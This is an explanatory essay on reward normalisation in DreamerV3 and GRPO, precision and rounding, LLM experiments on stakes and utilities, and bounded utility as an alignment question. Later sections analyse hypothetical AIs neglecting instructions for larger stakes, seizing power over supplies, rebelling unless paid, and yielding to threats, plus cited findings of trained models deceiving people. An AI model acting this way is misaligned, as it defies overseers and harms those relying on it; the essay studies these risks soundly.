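Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and practises on imagined futures. It uses the same settings for more than 150 tasks, including a fixed weight of 3 × 10^(−4) on the entropy bonus. To keep the bonus in proportion, it divides each advantage by max(1, S), where

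S = EMA(Per(R, 95) − Per(R, 5), 0.99)

Per(R, 95) is the 95th percentile of the returns in a batch of training data, and Per(R, 5) is the 5th. EMA is a moving average that shifts one per cent of the way towards the latest value at each update.

Hafner and colleagues use percentiles because a few outliers would otherwise shrink the other returns too much. Suppose the clinic agent's everyday returns span 10 and one return in a hundred is 10,000. The 95th percentile hardly moves, so ordering the antibiotics keeps its normalised advantage of 0.1. If one return in ten is 10,000 instead, S rises from 10 to about 110 after one update and about 6,300 after a hundred. Once S is close to 10,000, an agent facing only this choice would place the order about 58 per cent of the time, down from practically always.

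If a trillion lives are beyond the agent's influence and add the same amount to every return, both percentiles rise by that amount and S doesn't change. The antibiotics become negligible in training only if the agent finds larger differences between outcomes, not just a larger total.

DreamerV3 never lets its divisor fall below 1, so that small returns are left unchanged. Dividing by the standard deviation can fail when rewards are rare, because the standard deviation is then close to zero and dividing by it magnifies noise. When the researchers removed one technique at a time on 14 tasks, return normalisation was among the techniques that mattered most on average, though each technique was critical only for some tasks. DreamerV3 also did especially well on tests of robustness to the scale of rewards.

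DreamerV3 also compresses many of the numbers its networks predict, using symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1). Compression can change an agent's attitude to risk. An even chance of a return of 0 or 10,000 is worth 5,000 on average, but a network that learned the average compressed value and then converted it back would predict only 99, as if the agent had a logarithmic utility function. DreamerV3 avoids this for returns by predicting a probability for each of a set of widely spaced values and averaging those values, weighted by probability, in their original units.

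### Normalising among answers to one prompt

Many developers train language models to reason with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a checker scores them, and the algorithm gives answer i the advantage

A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

where the mean and standard deviation cover only the answers to that prompt. Training then makes answers with positive advantages more likely. As Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, point out, other algorithms that normalise advantages typically do so across a whole batch. The table shows the difference for a batch of two prompts with two answers each.

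| Method | Answers worth 0 and 1 | Answers worth 0 and 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the prompt's mean | −0.5 and 0.5 | −5,000 and 5,000 |
| Then divide by the batch's standard deviation | −0.00014 and 0.00014 | −1.41 and 1.41 |
| Divide by the prompt's own standard deviation (GRPO) | −1 and 1 | −1 and 1 |

Under GRPO, large rewards for other prompts therefore don't shrink small ones. But training also pushes as hard to save one patient in one prompt as to save 10,000 in another, much as normalising each decision separately removes differences in stakes between decisions. A large reward still shrinks the differences between small ones in the same group. If four answers to one prompt are worth 0, 0, 1 and 10,000, the answer worth 1 gets an advantage only 0.0002 higher than the answers worth 0.

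Dividing by the standard deviation of each question's scores also gives extra weight to questions the model almost always or almost never answers correctly, because their scores vary least. Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias. They also object that GRPO divides by the length of each answer, which reduces the penalty for long wrong answers. Their version, Dr. GRPO, drops both divisions.

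Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate the difficulty bias exactly for answers that are either right or wrong. If k of G answers are right, the standard deviation of the rewards is σ = √(k(G − k))/G. GRPO's update is proportional to σ, but without dividing by σ it would be proportional to σ². In groups of eight, a question with one right answer therefore gets 66 per cent of the weight of an evenly split question under GRPO, and 44 per cent without the division. With large groups, GRPO in effect maximises 2 arcsin √p, where p is the chance of a right answer, so raising p from 1 to 2 per cent counts about four times as much as raising it from 50 to 51 per cent.

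GRPO and Dr. GRPO both subtract a group's average reward from each answer's reward, but only GRPO then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In one paper's calculations on 215,608 mathematics problems, this division raises the share of the training signal going to very easy and very hard problems from 13.9 to 24.7 per cent. This may be useful, because in the paper's simulated training run GRPO made progress on the hardest problems while Dr. GRPO stalled. The model learns nothing from a group whose answers are all right or all wrong, which happens to an estimated 44 per cent of groups of eight in the same paper.

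Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, find a different bias when they count only groups with both right and wrong answers. If the model solves a problem 5 per cent of the time, a right answer should have an advantage of 0.95 before dividing by the standard deviation. In groups of eight it gets about 0.83 on average, because the right answer raises the group's mean. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove the bias. The bias is less serious than it sounds, because once groups with all right or all wrong answers are included, using the group's mean shrinks advantages by the same average factor of 7/8 for every problem, and a larger step size can make up for that. Yang and colleagues report better results on five mathematics benchmarks when they reweight the advantages, so the extra weight on hard problems may still help.

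### Overconfident predictions

When outcomes are uncertain, this kind of normalisation can distort what a model learns about probabilities. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the chance of an event and rewarded them with the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. In a simulation with 20 categories of question, GRPO pushed every prediction to 1 or 99 per cent, the lowest and highest values allowed. They then trained a language model, Qwen3-4B, to predict the effects of switching off genes. The average gap between its predictions and the actual frequencies was 0.29 with GRPO, 0.04 with GRPO without the division, and about 0.04 with two other standard algorithms.

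Suppose an event has a true probability of 90 per cent, and a group contains two answers from the model, 90 and 95 per cent. If the event happens, the 95 per cent answer earns 0.054 more than the other, and if not, it earns 0.693 less, so it is worse by 0.021 on average. GRPO divides by a different standard deviation in each case. With only two answers, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out, this keeps the sign of the difference and discards its size. The 95 per cent answer therefore gets an advantage of 1 nine times out of ten and −1 otherwise. Its average advantage is 0.8, so training favours it.

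Range normalisation changed the clinic agent's choices in the same way, by dividing the stakes in each possible world by their own size. *AlphaBet* (2026) trains a forecasting agent without this division and proves that dividing distorts predictions unless rewards vary equally under every outcome. The distortion can make predictions too bold or too cautious, or shift probability from one outcome to another.

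### Several rewards at once

Developers often add rewards for different goals, such as accuracy and correct formatting. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, show that this makes GRPO lose information. With two answers, total rewards of 0 and 1 give the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2, although the second pair differs on both goals. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) adds that the reward with the largest scale can dominate the shared standard deviation.

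GDPO normalises each reward separately within the group, adds up the results and normalises the total across the batch. In tests by Liu, Dong and their colleagues, models trained this way did better at mathematics, coding and calling software tools than models trained with GRPO. But if the clinic's designers used it to reward both saving patients and saving electricity, the two goals would start with equal influence, however little electricity was at stake. In practice, a small constant in the denominator keeps the tiniest differences from being scaled up this much. The designers could give patients more weight, but the researchers found that a model may still favour whichever goal is easier. It was more reliable to give the easier reward only when the answer did well enough on the harder goal. The clinic agent would then get no reward for saving electricity unless it had also placed its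 orders.

### From training signals to values

None of these scales shows what a trained model values. GRPO calculates advantages only during training, so a model in use has no group of answers to compare and no standard deviation to divide by. Training can teach a habit thoroughly with a weak signal if it repeats the signal often enough, and a strong signal can reinforce unintended behavior that happened to earn the reward. A model whose everyday rewards shrank during training doesn't necessarily have a bounded utility function, and one that received equal advantages for saving one patient and saving 10,000 doesn't necessarily care equally about both.

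The scales also depend on rewards, not on the model's beliefs. If someone tells a trained model that a trillion more lives exist, no algorithm recalculates its returns. The news may still change how the model treats five patients, depending on what it learned in training, but only testing its behaviour can show whether it does.

### Rounding

An agent that calculates utilities explicitly can fail to count the five patients even without training, because computers store numbers with limited precision. Double precision, the usual 64-bit format, keeps about 16 significant digits. Near 10^17, the numbers it can represent are 16 apart, so 10^17 + 5 is stored as 10^17. If the linear agent computes the total number of lives for each option and then subtracts, it gets a difference of exactly zero between saving the five and not saving them.

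Double precision can still represent a difference of five lives in a world of a trillion. Neural networks usually run at lower precision. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers near one million are 4,096 apart, so a difference of five would be lost to rounding even in the small world the agent started with.

The agent can avoid this rounding error by calculating the difference first. In double precision, (10^17 + 5) − 10^17 gives 0, but (10^17 − 10^17) + 5 gives 5. With the function u, the agent can compute the gain from n lives directly as nK/((B + K)(B + n + K)), instead of subtracting two utilities close to 1. For five lives in a world of a trillion, the gain is 5 × 10^(−18), which a computer can easily store.

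The order of addition matters too. If the agent adds five lives to 10^17 a hundred times, the total never changes. If it adds the hundred fives together first, the total rises by 496, which is as close to 500 as the format allows. Hafner and colleagues recommend the same precaution when DreamerV3 averages predictions of very different sizes. It should add the positive and negative values separately, from small to large, and then combine the two sums.

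An agent with the function v can still round every gain to zero, even if it calculates differences first. Every gain contains the factor e^(−B/K), which is e^(−1,000,000) in a world of a trillion lives. The smallest positive number in double precision is about 5 × 10^(−324), so the computer stores this factor as zero once the background passes about 745 million lives. If the agent values only lives, it can leave out this shared factor. It can also compare the logarithms of the gains, which are about −1,000,012.2 for saving five patients and −1,000,013.8 for saving one. With either method, it still prefers to save the five.

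## What experiments on language models show about magnitude and context

Researchers have to use a language model's answers to infer how much weight it gives to larger amounts, because nobody writes a utility function into the model. They have asked models to rate sums of money, choose between gambles, play games with numerical penalties and compare numbers of lives. The answers often depend on what else is in the prompt.

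### Rating sums of money

In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked ten models how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12 in a fifty-fifty lottery. The models answered on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). One was a base model, trained only to predict text. The other nine had also had post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and hold a conversation. The answers are self-reports, so they don't establish whether the models feel anything.

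All ten models rated each sum alone, in a separate prompt. Two of them, GPT-5 Nano and Kimi K2.5, also rated the sums one at a time with their earlier answers in view, and rated all 40 gains and losses together in a single prompt. Marks and Vollberg then fitted a curve to the ratings of gains,

v(x) = β × x^ρ

and a similar one to the ratings of losses. Here β is the rating of £1, and the exponent ρ measures how sharply the curve flattens. If ρ is 1, twice the money gets twice the rating. If ρ is close to 0, the amount hardly matters.

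When the nine post-trained models rated each sum alone, their exponents ranged from 0.01 to 0.37. At an exponent of 0.2, multiplying the money by sixty slightly more than doubles the rating. A standard estimate for people, based on their choices, is 0.88. When GPT-5 Nano and Kimi K2.5 rated all the sums together, their exponents rose to between 0.87 and 0.98, which is almost linear. The table gives the results for gains, with the ratings of £12 calculated from the fitted curves.

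| Model | What was in view | Exponent | Rating of £1 | Rating of £12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | One sum | 0.20 | 18 | 30 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Earlier answers | 0.56 | 11 | 44 |
| Kimi K2.5 | All the sums | 0.96 | 5 | 50 |
| GPT-5 Nano | One sum | 0.16 | 27 | 40 |
| GPT-5 Nano | Earlier answers | 0.34 | 21 | 48 |
| GPT-5 Nano | All the sums | 0.98 | 2 | 18 |

The same model's ratings can therefore look saturated or linear depending on what else is in the prompt. GPT-5 Nano rates a £1 win at 27 when it is presented alone and at about 2 in a list that goes up to £12. Larger sums make a small one look negligible here, but only in the ratings. A prompt that contains only £1 and a scale ending at 50 doesn't indicate what range of sums the scale must cover. Marks and Vollberg suggest that the model then relies on general associations between money and feelings, and that it calibrates its ratings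 against one another when the prompt includes other sums. A scale with a maximum also forces ratings to level off eventually, so flat ratings are weak evidence of a bounded utility function.

Rating everything together also changes the answer from a single number to a long list, and this alone might straighten the curve. When earlier answers are in view, the format stays the same and the exponents still move towards 1, which suggests that comparison matters. Individual curves varied a lot around the average. Across 30 simulated participants per model, each a separate run with its own random selection of questions, some curves were straight and others were almost steps. The pattern held in a second study, where the same two models rated percentage changes in a share price. The exponents were 0.26 to 0.43 for changes rated alone, 0.52 to 0.68 with earlier ratings in view, and 0.98 to 0.99 for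 changes rated together.

Most models also rated gains more strongly than equal losses when they saw each sum alone. Gemini 3 Flash put wins of £6 or more at the top of the scale but losses of that size only about halfway down. The base model, Llama 3.1 405B, showed the same asymmetry and a very flat curve, with an exponent of about 0.07, so post-training is probably not the only cause. However, the base model's data came from an earlier version of the prompts.

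### Choosing between gambles

Marks and Vollberg offered the models choices between even gambles and sure amounts. Five of the nine post-trained models, including Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 Nano, took the gamble at least 94 per cent of the time when its expected value was higher than the sure amount, and at most 10 per cent of the time when it was lower. If Kimi K2.5 had instead chosen using the curve from its isolated ratings, it would have accepted about 38 pence for certain in place of an even chance of £12.

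The other four were less consistent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 84 per cent of the better gambles and 11 per cent of the worse ones, and Llama 3.1 70B took 73 and 21 per cent. GPT-4o mini accepted more than half of the worse gambles, while Llama 4 Maverick rarely gambled. Most models showed some caution by taking the sure amount when the two options had equal expected value.

A model could have a single set of values and still show a gap between its ratings and its choices. Marks and Vollberg point out that a choice always presents at least two outcomes together, and that ratings also become closer to linear when a model can compare outcomes. They also tested whether a model's own ratings predicted its choices better than the amounts of money did, and found no reliable advantage. The ratings did best for Kimi K2.5 when it could see its earlier answers. There, they predicted its choices better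 than a single utility function fitted to all 30 simulated participants, but not better than separate functions fitted to each participant.

### Remembering which option was better

Comparing options can also distort a model's choices. In *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models*, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) had models play eight imaginary slot machines, which first appeared in four fixed pairs. One pair paid about $15 and $18 on average, the next $21 and $24, and so on up to $33 and $36. The prompt listed every past payout. The models then chose between machines from different pairs. GPT-4 Turbo often picked the better machine from one pair over the worse machine from another, even when the worse machine paid $3 more on average.

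The bias grew when the record stated how much more or less each machine had paid than the one it was paired with. Llama 2 70B then chose the $33 machine over the $18 machine in only 6 of 30 runs. But the bias disappeared when Hayes and colleagues told the models to estimate each machine's expected payout before choosing. The prompts without this instruction had also contained the information needed to choose correctly.

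They repeated the test with five tasks and four models in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (2024). Explicit comparisons raised the models' accuracy on the original pairs from 75 to 82 per cent, but lowered it on new combinations from 77 to 73 per cent. To explain the choices, the researchers fitted a formula for the value of each payout:

v = (1 − ω) × absolute value + ω × relative value

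The absolute value is the payout's position between the lowest and highest payouts seen so far in any pair. The relative value is its position between the lowest and highest payouts in that round, which amounts to range normalisation for each decision separately. The weight ω averaged 0.13 with the ordinary record and 0.26 with explicit comparisons.

Even these modest weights can reverse a choice. Suppose payouts run from $15 to $36, and the model compares an $18 machine that always paid more than its partner with a $21 machine that always paid less than its partner. Their absolute values are 0.14 and 0.29, and their relative values are 1 and 0. With a weight of 0.26 on relative value, the $18 machine is worth about 0.37 and the $21 machine about 0.21, so the model picks the $18 machine even though it pays less. With a weight of 0.13, the two are almost tied.

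A clinic agent with this bias might undervalue the antibiotics if its records always listed them beside a larger project, even after the project was no longer available. It would probably do better if its instructions made it work out what each option achieves. But the models in both studies date from 2023 and early 2024, and later models may behave differently.

Newer models are still sensitive to other kinds of context. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, asked 12 models to choose between a standard product and a more expensive, better one. Some prompts described the purchase as a treat or an upgrade, and others as a routine replacement, while the products and prices stayed the same. The average model was more than twice as likely to pick the expensive product when the prompt encouraged it to focus on enjoyment. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning did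 not reliably reduce the effect. The models did respond to price, and doubling the ratio of the prices made them 15 percentage points less likely to choose the expensive product. Because the prompts changed the description of a purchase and not its size, the results show how easily surrounding text affects a choice, but not how models respond to magnitude.

### Multiplying every payoff

An expected-utility agent should make the same choices if every payoff in a game is a thousand times larger. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tests this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In this version, each player gets a penalty of 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets no penalty and the other gets 10. The players know the game lasts ten rounds,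 and each tries to keep its own total penalty low.

The researchers multiplied all the penalties by one of ten numbers between 0.01 and 1,000. Each of five models played against copies of itself in five languages, for a total of 10,000 games. The table shows the lowest and highest rates of cooperation across the ten scales.

| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% |
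| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9% | 49.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% |

Han and colleagues shuffled the scale labels 2,000 times to see how large a difference between the lowest and highest rates would usually arise by chance. Differences as large as the real ones almost never appeared. The models also moved in different directions. Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated at ordinary scales, while Qwen became slightly less cooperative as the penalties grew. Averaging the five models reduces the difference to 15 percentage points, which hides most of Grok's change.

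Each player's prompt also described it as either cooperative or selfish, and the size of the penalties changed how models responded to this description. At the two smallest scales, where no penalty was above 1, all five models cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish. Gemini cooperated 46 percentage points less often when called cooperative than when called selfish at these scales, but 22 points more often at the larger scales. Claude's response reversed in the same way.

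The prediction that nothing should change applies only to an agent that cares about nothing but the penalties. Han and colleagues note that the prompt also contains a story about a criminal interrogation, which stays the same as the penalties grow. The clinic agent's preference for saving electricity had a similar effect, because a value of fixed size can matter more or less as the others change. But the simplest effect of a fixed preference for cooperating would be less cooperation as the penalties grew, and Grok cooperated more. A fixed amount of randomness doesn't explain Grok's behaviour either, because it would bring cooperation close to one half at the smallest scales.

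Most of the change happened at or below the original scale, and increases above it had no consistent effect. This may be because penalties such as 0.02 are rare in training text, and models split them into tokens differently from whole numbers. Provider-specific training or a distorted version of how people respond to stakes could also contribute. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It shows that the models don't treat the units of a game as arbitrary, but because each game used only one scale, it provides little evidence that they lose interest in small stakes when they learn of large ones.

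### Fitting utilities to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to recover a whole utility function from a model's preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed pairs of these to 23 models and asked each model to answer A or B for the outcome it preferred. The researchers asked each question several times and in both orders, because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first.

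They assumed that the utility of each outcome varies from one answer to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The chance of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ converts the difference into a probability. If the means are equal, the model picks each option half the time. If they differ by one unit of the combined spread, it picks the better one about 84 per cent of the time. A computer searches for the means and variances that best match the answers.

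This worked better for larger models, whose preferences were firmer and less often circular. For the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled sets of three outcomes had circular preferences. Larger models also valued a lottery closer to the average value of its possible outcomes, which is the value expected utility theory requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

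Mazeika and colleagues also varied the number of lives and other goods in an outcome. They fitted the curve

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

where N is the number of units, and report that it often matched very well. On this curve, going from 10 lives to 100 adds as much utility as going from 100 to 1,000. By comparing the curves for different countries, they estimated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Such a rate is the same at every quantity only if the two curves have the same slope, a.

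N was the number of lives in the option, and the questions didn't specify how many other people existed, so the logarithm doesn't measure how the clinic agent's concern for five patients falls in a larger world. If N were the total number of lives, one more would add about a/N, or a millionth as much in a world of a trillion as in a world of a million. But an agent could have a logarithmic curve for the number of lives it saves and completely ignore how many other people exist.

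The shape of the curve may also reflect how consistently a model chooses more than how much it values each outcome. The method assigns two outcomes utilities that are further apart when a model chooses between them more reliably. A model might pick 1,000 lives over 10 almost every time but sometimes fail to pick 11 over 10 because it often overlooks small differences between numbers. The fitted curve would then flatten even if the model valued every life equally whenever it took the difference into account. The lottery results are some evidence against this explanation, because they test the spacing of the utilities as well as their order.

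Critics have questioned whether the preferences are real or stable enough to support such curves. *Mind the Gap* (2026) asked 24 models for their stated preferences and let them answer that they had none or that it depended on the situation. Between 48 and 100 per cent of the answers were neutral, depending on the model. A forced choice turns all these answers into an A or a B. The original pattern still has some meaning, since random answers would not produce so few circular preferences, but a consistent forced answer can come from a preference too weak to affect anything the model does.

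*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that a model's deployment context changes how it ranks countries. This is a reason to doubt that a model has a fixed exchange rate between American and Japanese lives. The paper also tests whether context changes fitted utilities, using 50 outcomes that include averted deaths and extra years of life in seven regions. It assigns a utility of zero to "no change" in every context, so the utilities have a common starting point.

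Learned utilities have long been sensitive to wording. A model in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) gave a utility of 0.2 to a half-full cup and −1.7 to a half-empty one. The model also sometimes failed to give more weight to larger effects, although in a version of the trolley problem it preferred to sacrifice one life to save three.

### When lives depend on a model's work

A more direct test is whether a model works harder when more is at stake. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) first fits utilities to a model's choices between outcomes such as saving 1,000 people in a named country from terminal illness or 60 giant pandas from dying. It then gives the model a separate task in which success brings about one of these outcomes. The paper reports a gap between the fitted utilities and the model's behaviour. A model's stated preferences about numbers of lives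 are therefore an unreliable guide to how carefully it will do a job that supposedly saves them.

This design is close to the clinic agent's situation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the numbers. By default, the high-utility and low-utility outcomes can differ in who or what the model saves as well as in how many. More importantly, the design varies what the model's own success achieves, but not how much good exists whether or not the model succeeds.

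None of these experiments gives a model a task, then credible news that the world is far larger, and measures whether the model does the task less carefully. Researchers could test this with the clinic by having three groups of models order supplies after reading reports of the same length. The first group's report would be unrelated, the second's would describe a trillion people beyond the models' reach, and the third's would describe a trillion people the models could help with the same budget. The researchers could count missed orders and errors, and see whether a model skips an order for a small unrelated saving, such as using less electricity.

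A linear agent would neglect the patients only in the last case, where it has a better use for the money. An agent with the function u and a slight interest in saving electricity might also neglect them after reading about people it can't reach, but only if it was almost certain that the report was true. A model that kept placing its orders might therefore have a linear goal, or it might not believe the report, so the test would also have to measure how strongly the model believed it.

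## Whether this is an alignment hazard

Alignment is the problem of giving artificial agents the goals people want them to have. A clinic agent that stopped ordering antibiotics after hearing about distant people would be useless, but it might not be dangerous. An agent that comes to believe in a larger world could neglect its ordinary duties for larger stakes, lose interest because its goal is already met, become more willing to gamble, or overlook small differences because of noise or rounding. A safeguard against one of these failures can make another worse.

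### Neglecting ordinary duties for larger stakes

An agent that works for a clinic will neglect it for larger stakes only if its goal extends beyond the clinic, it believes it can affect the outside world, and nothing else in its goal gives it a reason to keep doing its duties. It would then spend the clinic's money and computing time on the larger project. An agent might also abandon its task for other reasons, so to identify this failure, investigators would have to find that it kept to the task until it came to believe that more was at stake elsewhere.

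Such an agent is arguably doing exactly what its designers asked. If every life counts equally, the van should go to the five hundred people rather than the five, and many designers would approve. They would be less pleased with an agent that let patients die for a one-in-a-trillion chance of something enormous. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, points out that an AI whose only goal was to maximise welfare might refuse instructions and work on a charitable project instead. Thornley and MacAskill think AI companies are unlikely to choose that goal, because they currently aim for something closer to following instructions within constraints.

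Bounding the agent's utility doesn't prevent this failure, because the agents with u and v also send the van to the five hundred. Keeping the number of lives out of the utility function would be more effective. A utility function can depend on what the agent does as well as on the state of the world. The clinic agent could get a utility of 1 for each week in which it places the orders its instructions call for, by permitted means, and 0 for any other week. A project elsewhere would then add no utility, however large it was.

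In principle, an agent that cares whether its actions are allowed can be as capable as one that cares only about results. Designers could train one agent to get results and a second to copy the first whenever the action is allowed. But this takes two training runs, and actions are harder to judge than results. A trading firm knows its profit every evening, but a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. Overseers may be unable to tell whether an agent much more capable than they are is obeying a rule against deceiving them.

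A narrow goal can still give an agent a reason to seek power. An agent that cares only about its own clinic might try to take over the national drug supply so that the clinic never runs short. Designers therefore also have to limit what the agent can do, for example by restricting its budget to supplies and blocking its access to other systems.

### How far a trained goal reaches

Designers who train a goal into an agent can't be sure how much of the world that goal covers. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) argues that AIs trained like today's most capable models could learn goals that conflict with human interests and apply well beyond the situations they met in fine-tuning, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour. The paper expects such AIs to pursue these goals by seeking power. An agent trained on one clinic's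 orders might come to value lives everywhere, or something else that happened to coincide with high reward.

Others reply that capable agents can care about much less than the whole world. A chess program plays far better than any human and never tries to break out of the game, because it considers only legal moves. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires an agent's preferences to be consistent, but doesn't require them to concern the whole world. So an agent can be an expected utility maximiser without wanting to control everything.

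This reply refutes the theoretical argument but not the prediction about training. The chess program is safe because its programmers gave it a fixed list of moves. An agent that can browse the web and run code has no such list, so its limits depend on what it learned. Proponents of this reply also accept that companies may stop insisting on narrow agents once they want AI to take on very broad tasks or are racing each other.

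The evidence so far addresses only part of the question, namely how far trained behaviour spreads. Forethought cites experiments in which training AIs to write insecure code also led them to deceive people and give malicious advice. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to be cautious about low-stakes gambles and then raised the stakes. Thornley and MacAskill report that the caution carried over substantially, but imperfectly, to astronomical stakes.

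Designers therefore can't assume that training on small tasks produces dispositions that apply only to small tasks. But these models were answering questions about imaginary gambles, so their answers don't show what the models care about or whether a model would abandon a real task for a larger cause.

Even a far-reaching goal may not make an agent seek power. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, considers an expected-utility maximiser with randomly chosen final goals. Roughly, he calls something a convergent instrumental goal if such an agent would more likely than not pursue it. He concludes that power is such a goal to some extent, but that in many situations nobody can say which option gives the agent more power without knowing what it wants. The prediction that agents will seek power is more useful for those with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly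 absolute power.

Tarsney's model has finitely many outcomes, so every utility function in it is bounded. A bound alone therefore doesn't remove the motive for power. The motive depends on how early the function flattens and how much the agent could get without taking control.

### When the goal is already met

One complaint about bounding an AI's utility is that the AI might settle for too little. If the universe turns out to be much larger than anyone thought, the AI might calculate that it already has 99.999% of achievable utility and decide that expanding further, or keeping people alive for longer, isn't worth it. An agent with the function u reaches 99.999% at about 100 billion lives, and one with v reaches it at only 11.5 million.

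The agent would decline to expand only if expansion meant losing or risking something it valued. An agent at 99.999 per cent of its maximum utility will accept up to a one in 100,000 risk of losing everything for a large enough gain. Someone who would accept a 1 per cent risk for a universe a million times richer will find this much too timid. Expansion could also make the existing lives safer, for instance by spreading them over several planets, which would give even a nearly satisfied agent a strong reason to expand.

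Some defenders of bounded utility answer that human values also level off, and at a modest scale. On one version of this view, an individual's utility levels off at around Dunbar's number, the roughly 150 people with whom a person can maintain stable relationships. Societies act on a larger scale because many individuals bargain with one another, and the values that result level off at around the present size of humanity. People mistake these shared values for their own because caring about everyone makes them look trustworthy. They then see the current population as an arbitrary place for their concern to level off, so they conclude that their utility has no bound.

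This is plausible as a description of how people behave, though many would say that they sincerely care about strangers and that their behaviour falls short of that concern. It would be a poor guide to setting the scale of a clinic agent. If K were 150, u would reach 99.999 per cent of its maximum at 15 million lives, which is less than the population of many countries. Designers who want an AI to act for a whole society need to base the scale on that society's values, which may change if people learn that the universe is larger.

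"Utility death" is the worry that an agent will work less hard as its marginal utility falls. Forethought rejects this worry because differences in utility describe only preferences between gambles. Rich people work less hard for a dollar because they also dislike effort. Thornley and MacAskill suggest training AIs to work equally hard no matter how much they already have.

The clinic agent that let patients die to save electricity had the same problem as the rich worker, because it valued electricity on a separate scale that didn't flatten. Designers can fix this by putting both goods inside the same function. In the world of a million lives, the electricity saving was worth 0.004 of a life. If the agent applies u to the number of lives plus 0.004 for each electricity saving, five patients are worth 1,250 of these savings in a world of any size. The designers would also have to avoid goals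 with a flat stretch, such as a threshold, because the agent would be indifferent between outcomes there.

### A changed appetite for risk

A larger world can also make it harder to keep an agent from rebelling. Thornley and MacAskill imagine a misaligned AI that can either rebel or cooperate. If it rebels, it has a 50 per cent chance of gaining almost unlimited resources and otherwise gets nothing. If it cooperates, it thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that its developers will pay it what they offered. If the AI values money linearly, the developers must offer it 98 per cent of what it could gain by rebelling. If its utility is 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is its wealth in dollars, $394 is enough. Spread over time at an interest rate of 10 per cent, that comes to about 10 cents a day.

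This is the function v with a scale of 100 dollars in place of a million lives. To see what a larger world does to the price, suppose the clinic agent faces the same choice, that its payment consists of extra lives, and that existing lives are safe whatever happens. If it gives a rebellion a chance p of adding unlimited lives and trusts the offer with probability q, the offer must exceed

K × ln(q/(q − p)) under v, and (B + K) × p/(q − p) under u.

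| Function | Offer needed when B is one million | Offer needed when B is a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98 per cent of what rebellion could add | 98 per cent of what rebellion could add |
| u | 100 million lives | 50 trillion lives |
| v | 3.9 million lives | 3.9 million lives |

After the news, it takes 500,000 times as many lives to satisfy the agent with u, although its goal and its chances are the same as before. Anyone who wanted it to rebel could try to convince it that the world was enormous, but they would have to make it nearly certain. If the agent still thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the world is small, only about 101 million lives are needed to satisfy it. If that chance falls to one in a million, about 33 trillion are needed. Developers can therefore protect such an agent by keeping it from becoming nearly certain about the size of the world from reports it can't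 check. They can also refuse to give it more authority just because it believes more is at stake.

The exponential function v removes the problem because an AI with this function is equally cautious whatever the background. Forethought recommends v partly for this reason. Trainers can also tell which choice to reward without knowing how much the AI thinks it already owns. Outsiders can't win the AI over with huge promises. For example, it would rather have a 51 per cent chance of $394 from its developers than a 50 per cent chance of the universe from someone else.

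Threats are more of a problem. The recommended function has a maximum but no minimum, so it puts no limit on how bad a loss can be. Thornley and MacAskill describe an AI that values blue paperclips and dislikes red ones, with a utility of 1 − e^(−0.01p), where p is the number of blue ones minus the number of red. It would give up an otherwise certain gain of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. Someone could exploit this with a version of Pascal's mugging. Each additional 461 red paperclips in a threat makes it a hundred times worse, so even reducing the threat's probability in proportion to its size would hardly help. The clinic agent is less exposed because the number of lives can't fall below zero.

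An AI this afraid of catastrophe might also rebel to gain enough control to prevent one. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent, and rebelling would reduce it to 10 per cent because a successful rebellion would prevent the catastrophe. If the AI cooperates, the chance stays at 20 per cent, but in just over half of those cases it will have been paid and can use the money to make things slightly better. Under the exponential function, the payment reduces the loss to about 1/51 of what it would otherwise be, however bad the catastrophe is. The chance of a catastrophe with no payment is 9.8 per cent, so the AI narrowly prefers to cooperate.

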